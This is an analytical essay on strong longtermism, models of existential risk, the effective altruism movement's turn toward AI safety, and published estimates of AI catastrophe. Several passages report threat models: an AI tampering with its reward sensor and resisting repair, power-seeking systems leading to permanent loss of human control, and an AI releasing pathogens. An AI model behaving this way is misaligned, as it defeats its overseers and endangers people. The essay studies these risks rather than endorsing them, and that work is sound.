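### "The Case for Strong Longtermism"

Greaves and MacAskill discuss fanaticism as part of a longer argument about the far future, which they define as everything after about the next 100 years. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

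They compare spending on the far future with bednets, which they assume save a life for about $4,000. At that price, $4 million saves about 1,000 people, which is the safe option in their example. The table below scales their estimates for other projects to $4 million, assuming that a smaller sum has a proportionally smaller effect. The last two columns use their low estimate and their most cautious estimate of the number of future lives.

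| Use of $4 million | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Expected lives saved if 10¹⁸ lie ahead | Expected lives saved if 10¹⁴ lie ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | Not applicable | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 90 trillion | 11,000 | 1 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 7 in a trillion | 7 million | 700 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 in 25 million | 40 billion | 4 million |

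A donor with $4 million to give to pandemic prevention faces something close to the one-in-a-trillion gamble, so the gamble is less far-fetched than it looks. On the most cautious estimate of the future, only the AI work would save more lives than bednets, and the figures for it have the least support. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, and assume that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists. If both figures were 0.001%, spending the $4 million on AI work would save 40 lives on the cautious estimate, far fewer than bednets would. They regard that combination as unreasonable, but concede that this is contentious.

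They call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply partly that avoiding it may have unacceptable implications, for the reasons Beckstead and Thomas gave. They also doubt that the probabilities are small enough to matter when a whole society is deciding. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, while people sensibly wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, a trip with about a one-in-a-million risk of death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects that wearing a helmet or a seat belt takes very little sacrifice, so these examples don't show that one-in-a-million odds justify a large one.

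The case is harder to make for individuals. On the same figures, a $10,000 gift has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that people seldom act on probabilities that low. A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would consider the gift worthless. But if 100,000 donors reasoned this way, they would together withhold $1 billion that had a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Thresholds are therefore a weaker objection to longtermism than they first appear. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that even people who ignore tiny probabilities should remain longtermists.

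Greaves and MacAskill also want to persuade readers who reject the total view of population ethics or who are not utilitarians. They argue that an AI takeover differs from ordinary extinction because a huge population might exist afterwards, and even someone who sees no loss in people never being born can care how well that population lives. Since the population might consist mostly of AI systems, this argument requires that their lives can matter morally.

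To non-utilitarians, they argue that people ought to choose a nearly optimal option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral constraint forbids it. They give the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, who would have had only a tiny effect on any other individual. They acknowledge in a footnote that this example does not involve passing up a chance to save many identifiable people. Choosing the far future over bednets may well involve passing up such a chance.

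### Thorstad's calculation

A critic can also accept expected value, and the total view as well, and still dispute the size of the prize. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, does this with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is

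*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only 4*v*. The future might last a billion years, but it almost certainly won't.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for all the later ones, which adds up to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

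(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

The level of risk cancels out. With *r* = 20% and *f* = 10%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points, survival is worth five centuries, and the gain is 0.1*v*. If the risk were only 2%, the same 10% cut would raise the chance of survival by 0.2 points, but survival would be worth 50 centuries, so the gain would again be 0.1*v*. When the risk is higher, a 10% cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future it protects is shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than *v*.

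If about ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20%, surviving this century gains 50 billion lives in expectation, far short of the quintillion in Greaves and MacAskill's gamble. A one-in-a-trillion chance of securing those 50 billion lives is worth 0.05 lives, compared with 1,000 for the safe option.

Thorstad tried several changes to the model that might support the larger numbers. If the future gets better over time, with the value of a century growing in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the 10% cut is worth 0.5*v*. If the value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5*v*, and if it grows with the cube, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, 60.5*v*. People today might also be able to reduce the risk in later centuries, but even a 10% reduction in every century is worth only about 0.56*v*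 in the original model. These benefits are considerable, since *v* is the value of a whole century of human life, but they are not astronomical.

### The time of perils

The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth *v* ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000*v*, and raising the chance of survival by two percentage points gains 200*v*. This is 2,000 times the gain under constant risk. Thorstad calls the assumption that the danger is temporary the time of perils hypothesis, borrowing a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

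The hypothesis has to be true in a strong form, in which the period of danger is short and the risk afterward is very low. The table below shows how the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk depends on how long the 20% risk lasts.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
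| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life probably follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

Existential risk might fall if humanity became wiser. Sagan thought that humanity had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and that its survival depended on wisdom catching up. Ord likewise hopes that humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how these changes would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world could increase their governments' reason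 to protect humanity at most twentyfold.

A more rigorous argument comes from the economics of pollution. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they may spend more on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, this can eventually drive existential risk toward zero. Thorstad considers it among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that consumption creates the danger in the model, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame new technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but in practice each country would like others to pay for the world's safety.

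Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all natural risks over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all existential risks. An engineered pandemic could reach Mars by spaceship, and a hostile superintelligence would be unlikely to spare a few colonists. The distances between stars might give real protection, but humanity would need many millennia to spread that far. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disputes Thorstad's treatment of space but agrees that humanity probably won't last without some "real game-changer".

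Thorstad mentions only in a footnote that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He leaves this argument aside as too complicated for one paper. This is a serious omission, because the people who worry most about AI often expect it to change everything within a short period. But a single entity with permanent control over humanity closely resembles the world tyranny that Bostrom and Greaves would count as an existential catastrophe. For the hypothesis to hold this way, the entity must be both benign and powerful enough to remove the other risks.

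Nobody has to be certain that the danger will pass. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, argues that future levels of risk are so uncertain that longtermists need not rely on tiny probabilities. The model bears this out. Someone who gives the favourable case (20% this century, 0.01% afterwards) a 10% chance, and constant risk a 90% chance, should value the 10% cut at

(0.1 × 200*v*) + (0.9 × 0.1*v*) = about 20*v*.

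Even if the favourable case has only a 1% chance, the cut is worth about 2*v*. This is the best answer to Thorstad so far. It makes existential risk a very important problem even for someone who thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, though most of the value then comes from a scenario this person does not expect.

It does not restore Bostrom's figures. Even his smallest total assumes a billion years of life on Earth. For humanity to have just a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, extinction risk must average below about two in a million per century. Thorstad's later paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, argues that leading models greatly inflate the value of reducing risk because they leave out morally relevant parameters.

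### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume that people can tell which actions make a catastrophe less likely. Even a shopping trip can affect which people are born centuries from now. Philosophers call the resulting inability to judge long-run effects "cluelessness". Greaves and MacAskill reply that the unforeseeable effects of everyday choices are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out in expectation. They add that work on AI safety foreseeably makes AI safer, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to do so than to make AI less safe.

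Greaves and MacAskill's own example of a longtermist in the Middle Ages is more troubling. Such a person would not have thought of promoting science, and might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people today can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of, and that a decision can be rational even if it would look wrong to someone better informed. Both points are true, but a medieval longtermist could also have used them to defend spreading Christianity by violence.

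Their better reply is that some effects last without anyone having to foresee the details. They call a condition a "persistent state" if the world, once in it, tends to stay in it for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest case. Someone who prevents it does not need to know what people will want in the year 10,000, only that there will be people and that their lives will probably be worth living. But the reply works only if survival is persistent too, which it isn't if Thorstad's constant 20% risk is right.

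Even with asteroids, the easy case, it is not obvious which projects reduce the danger. By 2012 an American survey costing $71 million had found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide. Finding asteroids seems safe, but Ord, as Thorstad reports, thinks research into deflecting them would be a bad idea, because the same technology would have military and mining uses that are more likely to send an asteroid toward the Earth than away from it. If experts can disagree about whether this research would raise or lower the risk, they can certainly disagree about projects involving newer technologies.

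Greaves and MacAskill, like Bostrom, recommend research when people don't know what would help. They add that people can save their money until a better opportunity appears, so critics must show that today's projects are weak and also be nearly certain that nobody will ever find a better one. This still gives little guidance on how much money to divert from bednets in the meantime.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) built two models in which making a predictable difference gets harder further into the future. In both, the case for longtermism holds up well for someone who simply maximises expected value and is willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible assumptions about the world, however, the case depends heavily on those minuscule probabilities. People who would save the 1,000 lives in Greaves and MacAskill's choice could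 then reasonably put the near future first.

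## From charity to existential risk, 2009 to 2022

The earliest effective altruist organisations set out to help people already alive. In 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year, pledging $21 million. In the United States, two former hedge-fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities did the most good per dollar. Both organisations favoured cheap remedies with a record of success, such as bednets and deworming pills.

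Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, recount that Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming in 2012, after researchers found significant errors in the data behind it. One effective altruist told them that trials were expensive and often found barely any difference, and that "people have gotten tired of that level of rigour". Donors who have accepted rough figures for deworming may be more willing to accept them for AI. But researchers can rerun a deworming trial, whereas they cannot observe whether a grant prevented extinction. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, observe that funders of work on AI catastrophe therefore get very little feedback on whether their strategy is working.

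### Three circles

Effective altruism formed from philosophers in Oxford, donors who wanted evidence that their donations did good, and the "rationalists", an online community devoted to clearer thinking. The rationalists gathered around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and a group blog, LessWrong. In 2000 Yudkowsky had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally to speed up the creation of an AI more capable than people. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute shifted its focus to the dangers of such an AI in 2005, after its staff realised that it might cause human extinction.

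Bostrom had discussed these subjects with members of MIRI for years on mailing lists, some of them about transhumanism. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, so academics were studying existential risk in the same city where Ord and MacAskill recruited donors. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up a counterpart at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

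MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a typical career, in February 2011. In *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, MacAskill recalls that this moved the Oxford donors' focus "away from just charity and onto ethical life-optimisation more generally". The two organisations needed a parent charity to pay staff, and 17 people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the vote to 5 December 2011. They meant the name for an umbrella organisation that the public would rarely notice, but the whole movement adopted it.

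Some rationalists reasonably object to histories that begin in Oxford, since GiveWell and LessWrong were already attracting people with much the same ideas before Giving What We Can existed. In 2007, the year they started GiveWell, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld met several people from the rationalist circle. Two early acquaintances, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, referred Karnofsky to Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste and told him that AI was a particularly important risk. Existential risk was therefore part of the movement's thinking from early on, although it received little of the money for years.

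### Why Open Philanthropy changed its mind

The money came largely because Karnofsky changed his mind. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which grew out of GiveWell and gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He explained his reasoning at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

At first Karnofsky found the topic fascinating but would not fund it. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he assumed that experts had strong objections they had not bothered to write down. He also thought MIRI's staff overrated themselves, since they seemed to think they might build a human-level AI on their own, well ahead of everybody else. Many of MIRI's supporters told him that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. Karnofsky and MIRI both rejected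 this argument.

MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. In a long critique published in 2012, Karnofsky objected that engineers might instead build "tools", which would give people information and leave the decisions to them. He suspected that the experts had the same objection but had not written it down.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing MIRI's concerns, but weren't interested or feared looking unserious. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a superintelligent AI might escape human control. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell,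 a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher raise the distinction between tools and agents.

A conference in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that the hidden objections did not exist. Afterward, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published an open letter, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Technical progress had also weakened Karnofsky's own objection. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, looked like a faster route to agents than to tools, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect.

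Karnofsky was right to stop treating experts' silence as a refutation of the argument, but it was only weak evidence in the argument's favor, because the experts had barely thought about it. He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the issue than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He also wrote that his growing respect for effective altruists made him more inclined to trust arguments associated with them. That trust might have been well placed, but it meant that a mistake common among effective altruists could also affect how Open Philanthropy spent its money.

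In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI would be a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then applied the movement's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability to it in a second post. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was much more confident that it was at least 1%. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but saw two ways in which they could be catastrophic:

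- Misuse. Terrorists or authoritarian governments might use AI to develop other enormously powerful technologies.
- Accidents. A capable system might pursue a goal that its programmers had specified badly. A system trained to maximise a reward signal, for example, might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then resist any attempt to repair it.

He also worried about job losses and inequality, but gave them lower priority because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders.

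Karnofsky judged the cause highly neglected because few of the people working on the risks had much experience of mainstream AI research, and few AI researchers had any incentive to work on them. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be wasted. He now thought that researchers could study some of the technical problems, and that steady funding would build a field of people able to help later, even if the early research produced nothing useful.

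A 10% chance of transformative AI is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging, but it is not the same as a 10% chance of catastrophe. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, and he did not estimate how much a grant would reduce that likelihood. He called the decision a bet in keeping with "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures to achieve a few very large successes. He also warned that it would be easy to do harm. Publicity about the risks had already led to inaccurate media coverage, which might bring premature regulation.

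According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million in this area by 2023. It gave about $14 million to MIRI, but the new funding also reduced MIRI's influence. MIRI's researchers thought that making AI safe was extraordinarily hard and that AI would at some point improve very suddenly. Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano expected slower progress and more tractable problems, so experimenting on real systems and working alongside AI companies seemed worthwhile to them.

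### Careers and books

Money could not immediately produce people with the right skills. 80,000 Hours had been advising graduates on which careers do the most good, and it could direct some of them to AI. This choice had drawbacks for academics. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he were "a better person" he might spend more time on AI safety, but he would lose his funding and could support fewer students.

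A graduate student said he had rejected the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after "thinking more about population ethics". Population ethics can show that a catastrophe would be worse than he had supposed, but not that he had been wrong about machine learning. If he had thought the risk was very small but not zero, his change of mind makes sense on expected-value grounds, though it then depends on the disputed reasoning about small chances and huge stakes.

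Ord and MacAskill, the founders of Giving What We Can, took the argument to a general audience. Ord published *The Precipice*, the source of his one-in-six estimate, in 2020. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, made a broader case for longtermism and gave as much attention to the values that might govern a surviving civilisation as to survival itself. Both regarded longtermism as an extension of evidence-based giving.

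Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's fiercest critics, objected to MacAskill's treatment of nature. In the podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres said that MacAskill suggests destroying the biosphere might be good on balance, because fewer wild animals would be left to suffer. MacAskill's conclusion depends on wild animals' lives being worse than nothing on average, which he considered plausible but uncertain. Even so, the passage shows that weighing welfare impartially can lead to conclusions far from what most people mean by protecting the future.

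Many effective altruists did not follow their leaders in prioritizing existential risk. Peter Singer, whose writings on poverty had inspired much of the movement, had reservations about putting it ahead of fighting poverty. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues of "a little bit of a disconnect" between the leadership and the rest of the community. A fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute recalled that the movement had begun with fairly clear measures of the cost of saving a life, which made it easy to rank causes like malaria and deworming. Those causes looked much weaker once the calculation included astronomical numbers of future people. He hoped that effective altruists were following the evidence and not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

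### Self-taught experts

Taillandier and colleagues asked how effective altruists came to see themselves as competent to make such decisions. They combined three studies they had begun separately, on neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. The AI study drew on documents and 61 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism in California, Oxford, Cambridge and London.

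In all three areas, they found that effective altruists gave their own rankings more weight than the judgements of established specialists, while often admitting that they lacked credentials. "So, everybody is self-taught," one interviewee said, after pointing out that hedge-fund workers had started GiveWell, philosophers had started Giving What We Can and Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school. Some scientists and entrepreneurs working on cultured meat resented this. One complained of people "making some little, tiny equation" to justify their spending in fields they knew little about.

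Outsiders could do useful work in tropical medicine by paying for more treatment, because doctors already knew how to treat the diseases. AI safety had no proven methods and no settled profession to consult, so effective altruists set out to create the expertise themselves. Taillandier and colleagues argue that the formal criteria left much room for intuition, and that the turn toward AI came from struggles between people with different moral and economic expectations. They reject the idea that it followed logically from the movement's philosophy.

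Karnofsky's account supports the claim about intuition, since he openly relied on judgement calls. It also shows him changing his mind in response to unexpected events, such as the reception of *Superintelligence*. The interviews are good evidence of how people in the movement reasoned, but they can't show how many members reasoned that way. Outsiders who lack credentials may still be right.

### How the community grew

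Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues took a different approach to studying the same community, in a project they began at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. They published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in *First Monday* in 2024. They observed web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and analysed research papers, a method that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes as ethnography. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and that four practices sustain it.

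Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the community's web forums and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers on the forums. By then the community has influenced the student's beliefs, career and friendships.

Effective altruists estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and these estimates affect what people choose to work on. But nobody has a reliable method for making them. Open Philanthropy's staff concluded in 2015 that neither surveys of experts nor extrapolation from current progress could be trusted to anticipate breakthroughs.

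Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, before or instead of submitting to a journal. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people who want to join the Alignment Forum must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on AI alignment for a living is not enough. This system makes discussion fast, but researchers outside the circle complain that newcomers to the field rediscover methods that others have already published.

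Open Philanthropy held a contest in 2023 for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions, and six winners shared $225,000. The contest is some evidence against a charge of insularity, since the funder paid people to challenge its views. But entrants had to address questions the funder considered important, and the funder chose the winners.

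Most academic disciplines also have career advisers, journals and prizes, and their members tend to know one another. AI safety differs because so few funders pay for so much of this. Transformer, which itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that effective altruists are a small part of global health work but dominate AI safety, partly because they entered the field so early. A young researcher may therefore depend on the same small group for training, a salary and an audience. This gives people a reason to agree with one another even when everyone is sincere. It does not show that they are wrong, and Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the community's claims about AI were true.

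### The FTX Future Fund

Ahmed began the study because funding had suddenly increased. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the movement's best-known example of "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate the income. He had worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017 before going into cryptocurrency trading. In February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to support longtermist projects. The fund, which MacAskill advised, committed more than $100 million within months.

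The money reached people with no attachment to the movement. Ahmed told Hendrix that the fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. The professors regarded this as an ordinary grant and did not ask about the ideas behind it. The fund also announced a competition for essays on AI risk. Open Philanthropy later held one in its place, with far smaller prizes.

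FTX collapsed in November 2022 after customers discovered that it could not return their deposits. The Future Fund's staff and MacAskill resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

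Critics asked whether the movement's ideas had encouraged the crime. Earlier in 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried whether he would repeatedly take a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, but after ten rounds the world has about a 0.1% chance of still existing. Beckstead and Thomas describe this recklessness, which Bankman-Fried held as a practical attitude while in charge of other people's savings. Effective altruism as Pummer and MacAskill define it forbids stealing for a good cause, so the fraud broke the movement's stated rules. Those rules had not stopped its leaders from accepting his money and letting him benefit from their reputation.

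Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors early on why the study would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. The community grew instead, although the movement's name suffered more lasting damage than its work on AI did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed. Public interest in AI then rose sharply, and Open Philanthropy could still fund the work.

### Dropping the name

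Over the next few years, many people who had called themselves effective altruists began to say only that they worked on AI safety. Some local groups took neutral names, and some university groups turned into AI safety clubs. The organization 80,000 Hours, which had built its reputation on comparing the world's problems, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well.

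Advocates had reasons besides the scandal to drop the name. Explaining population ethics first does little to win allies in government and industry. Many recruits had never accepted the philosophy, and they didn't need it to fear an AI catastrophe within their own lifetimes.

Some effective altruists thought that their colleagues were giving up too much. "AI safety" can mean anything from preventing extinction to preventing petty scams, and they reported meeting people who had completed an introductory course without seeming to know that existential risk was a concern. They also feared that organisations that moderated their message to gain influence would keep putting off using that influence. They thought a movement that stopped comparing causes would have no way of noticing that it had chosen the wrong one. Others replied that they had chosen AI safety by comparing causes, and that repeating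 the comparison forever would help nobody.

The change also makes the movement's influence harder to trace. Hendrix asked Ahmed whether the community habitually disclosed its links, as researchers funded by the tobacco industry must. Ahmed said she had seen the opposite, and that some members advised one another on the forums not to mention that a project was related to effective altruism.

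## How likely the catastrophes are said to be, 2008 to 2026

People who choose careers in AI safety without accepting longtermism usually do so because they think a catastrophe is fairly likely. Bostrom and some of MIRI's supporters had argued that even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe was worth pursuing. By the early 2020s, advocates more often argued that the chance of catastrophe was not tiny. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, without counting anyone's descendants. This argument only partly avoids the problem of acting on tiny odds, because the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe may still be minute.

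The estimates hardly rose, but how much of the argument depended on them changed. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential catastrophe below 25%. The median guess for extinction at an Oxford conference in 2008 was 19%, and Ord's 2020 figure for existential catastrophe was one in six, or about 17%. These numbers cover different events and periods, but none is small.

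### Guesses from Oxford

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked people at a conference in July 2008 for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% each for superintelligent AI and weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for war, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%, though Sandberg wrote of "large, unlikely risks" in his blog post about the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008).

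Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophe probably worry about it more than most. The answers also reflected what the field was discussing at the time. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place in 2008, but the table of risks in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* does not list them separately.

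Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. He reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that AI surpasses human abilities within the century by a 20% chance that this ends in catastrophe. Changing the first number to 100% would raise his estimate to 20%, while changing only the second to 1% would lower it to 0.5%. Ord warned that each of his risk estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI.

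### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, tried to show more of the working. In a 2021 report he broke an AI catastrophe before 2070 into six steps, and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act strategically and have advanced abilities (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
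3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = about 5%.

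Critics can point to the step they reject, which they could not do with a bare guess. But small changes to the steps change the total a lot. If every step were ten percentage points more likely (with the last at 100%), the total would be about 13%, and if every step were ten points less likely, it would be 1.6%. People also tend to give a middling probability to a step they can't picture clearly, and six answers of 60% multiply to about 5% whatever the subject is. The method can also underestimate the risk, since a catastrophe might happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

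Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, a page that collects such estimates, reviewers who used the same steps as his model still arrived at different probabilities.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Advocates often cite surveys of machine-learning researchers, because most of them have no connection to effective altruism. In a survey published in 2017, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)". The research group AI Impacts ran a similar survey in 2022, but only about 17% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

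The 2022 results also depended on the wording. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median respondent said 5%. AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was as a result of people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such an outcome. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers don't regard the danger as negligible, but poor evidence that the probability is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

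### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most careful attempt to improve these estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to converge in their forecasts.

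The forecasters' estimates did not converge. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
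|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Experts and superforecasters differed most over AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was nearly the same for nuclear war. AI experts gave about eight times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, and nuclear experts gave about seven times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement over AI seems to come from a general outlook on danger rather than from anything the experts knew about AI.

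The superforecasters mainly argued that killing everyone would be difficult in practice. An AI would have to kill people in the Sahara, on small islands and in uncontacted tribes, who pose no threat to it, while armed states tried to destroy it. Many superforecasters also thought that AI was being overhyped, as it had been for decades. The more worried participants answered that progress was already faster than experts had predicted, that an AI might release engineered pathogens, and that people would hand it control of critical systems because it was so efficient.

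Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, which may have drawn people's answers toward that number.

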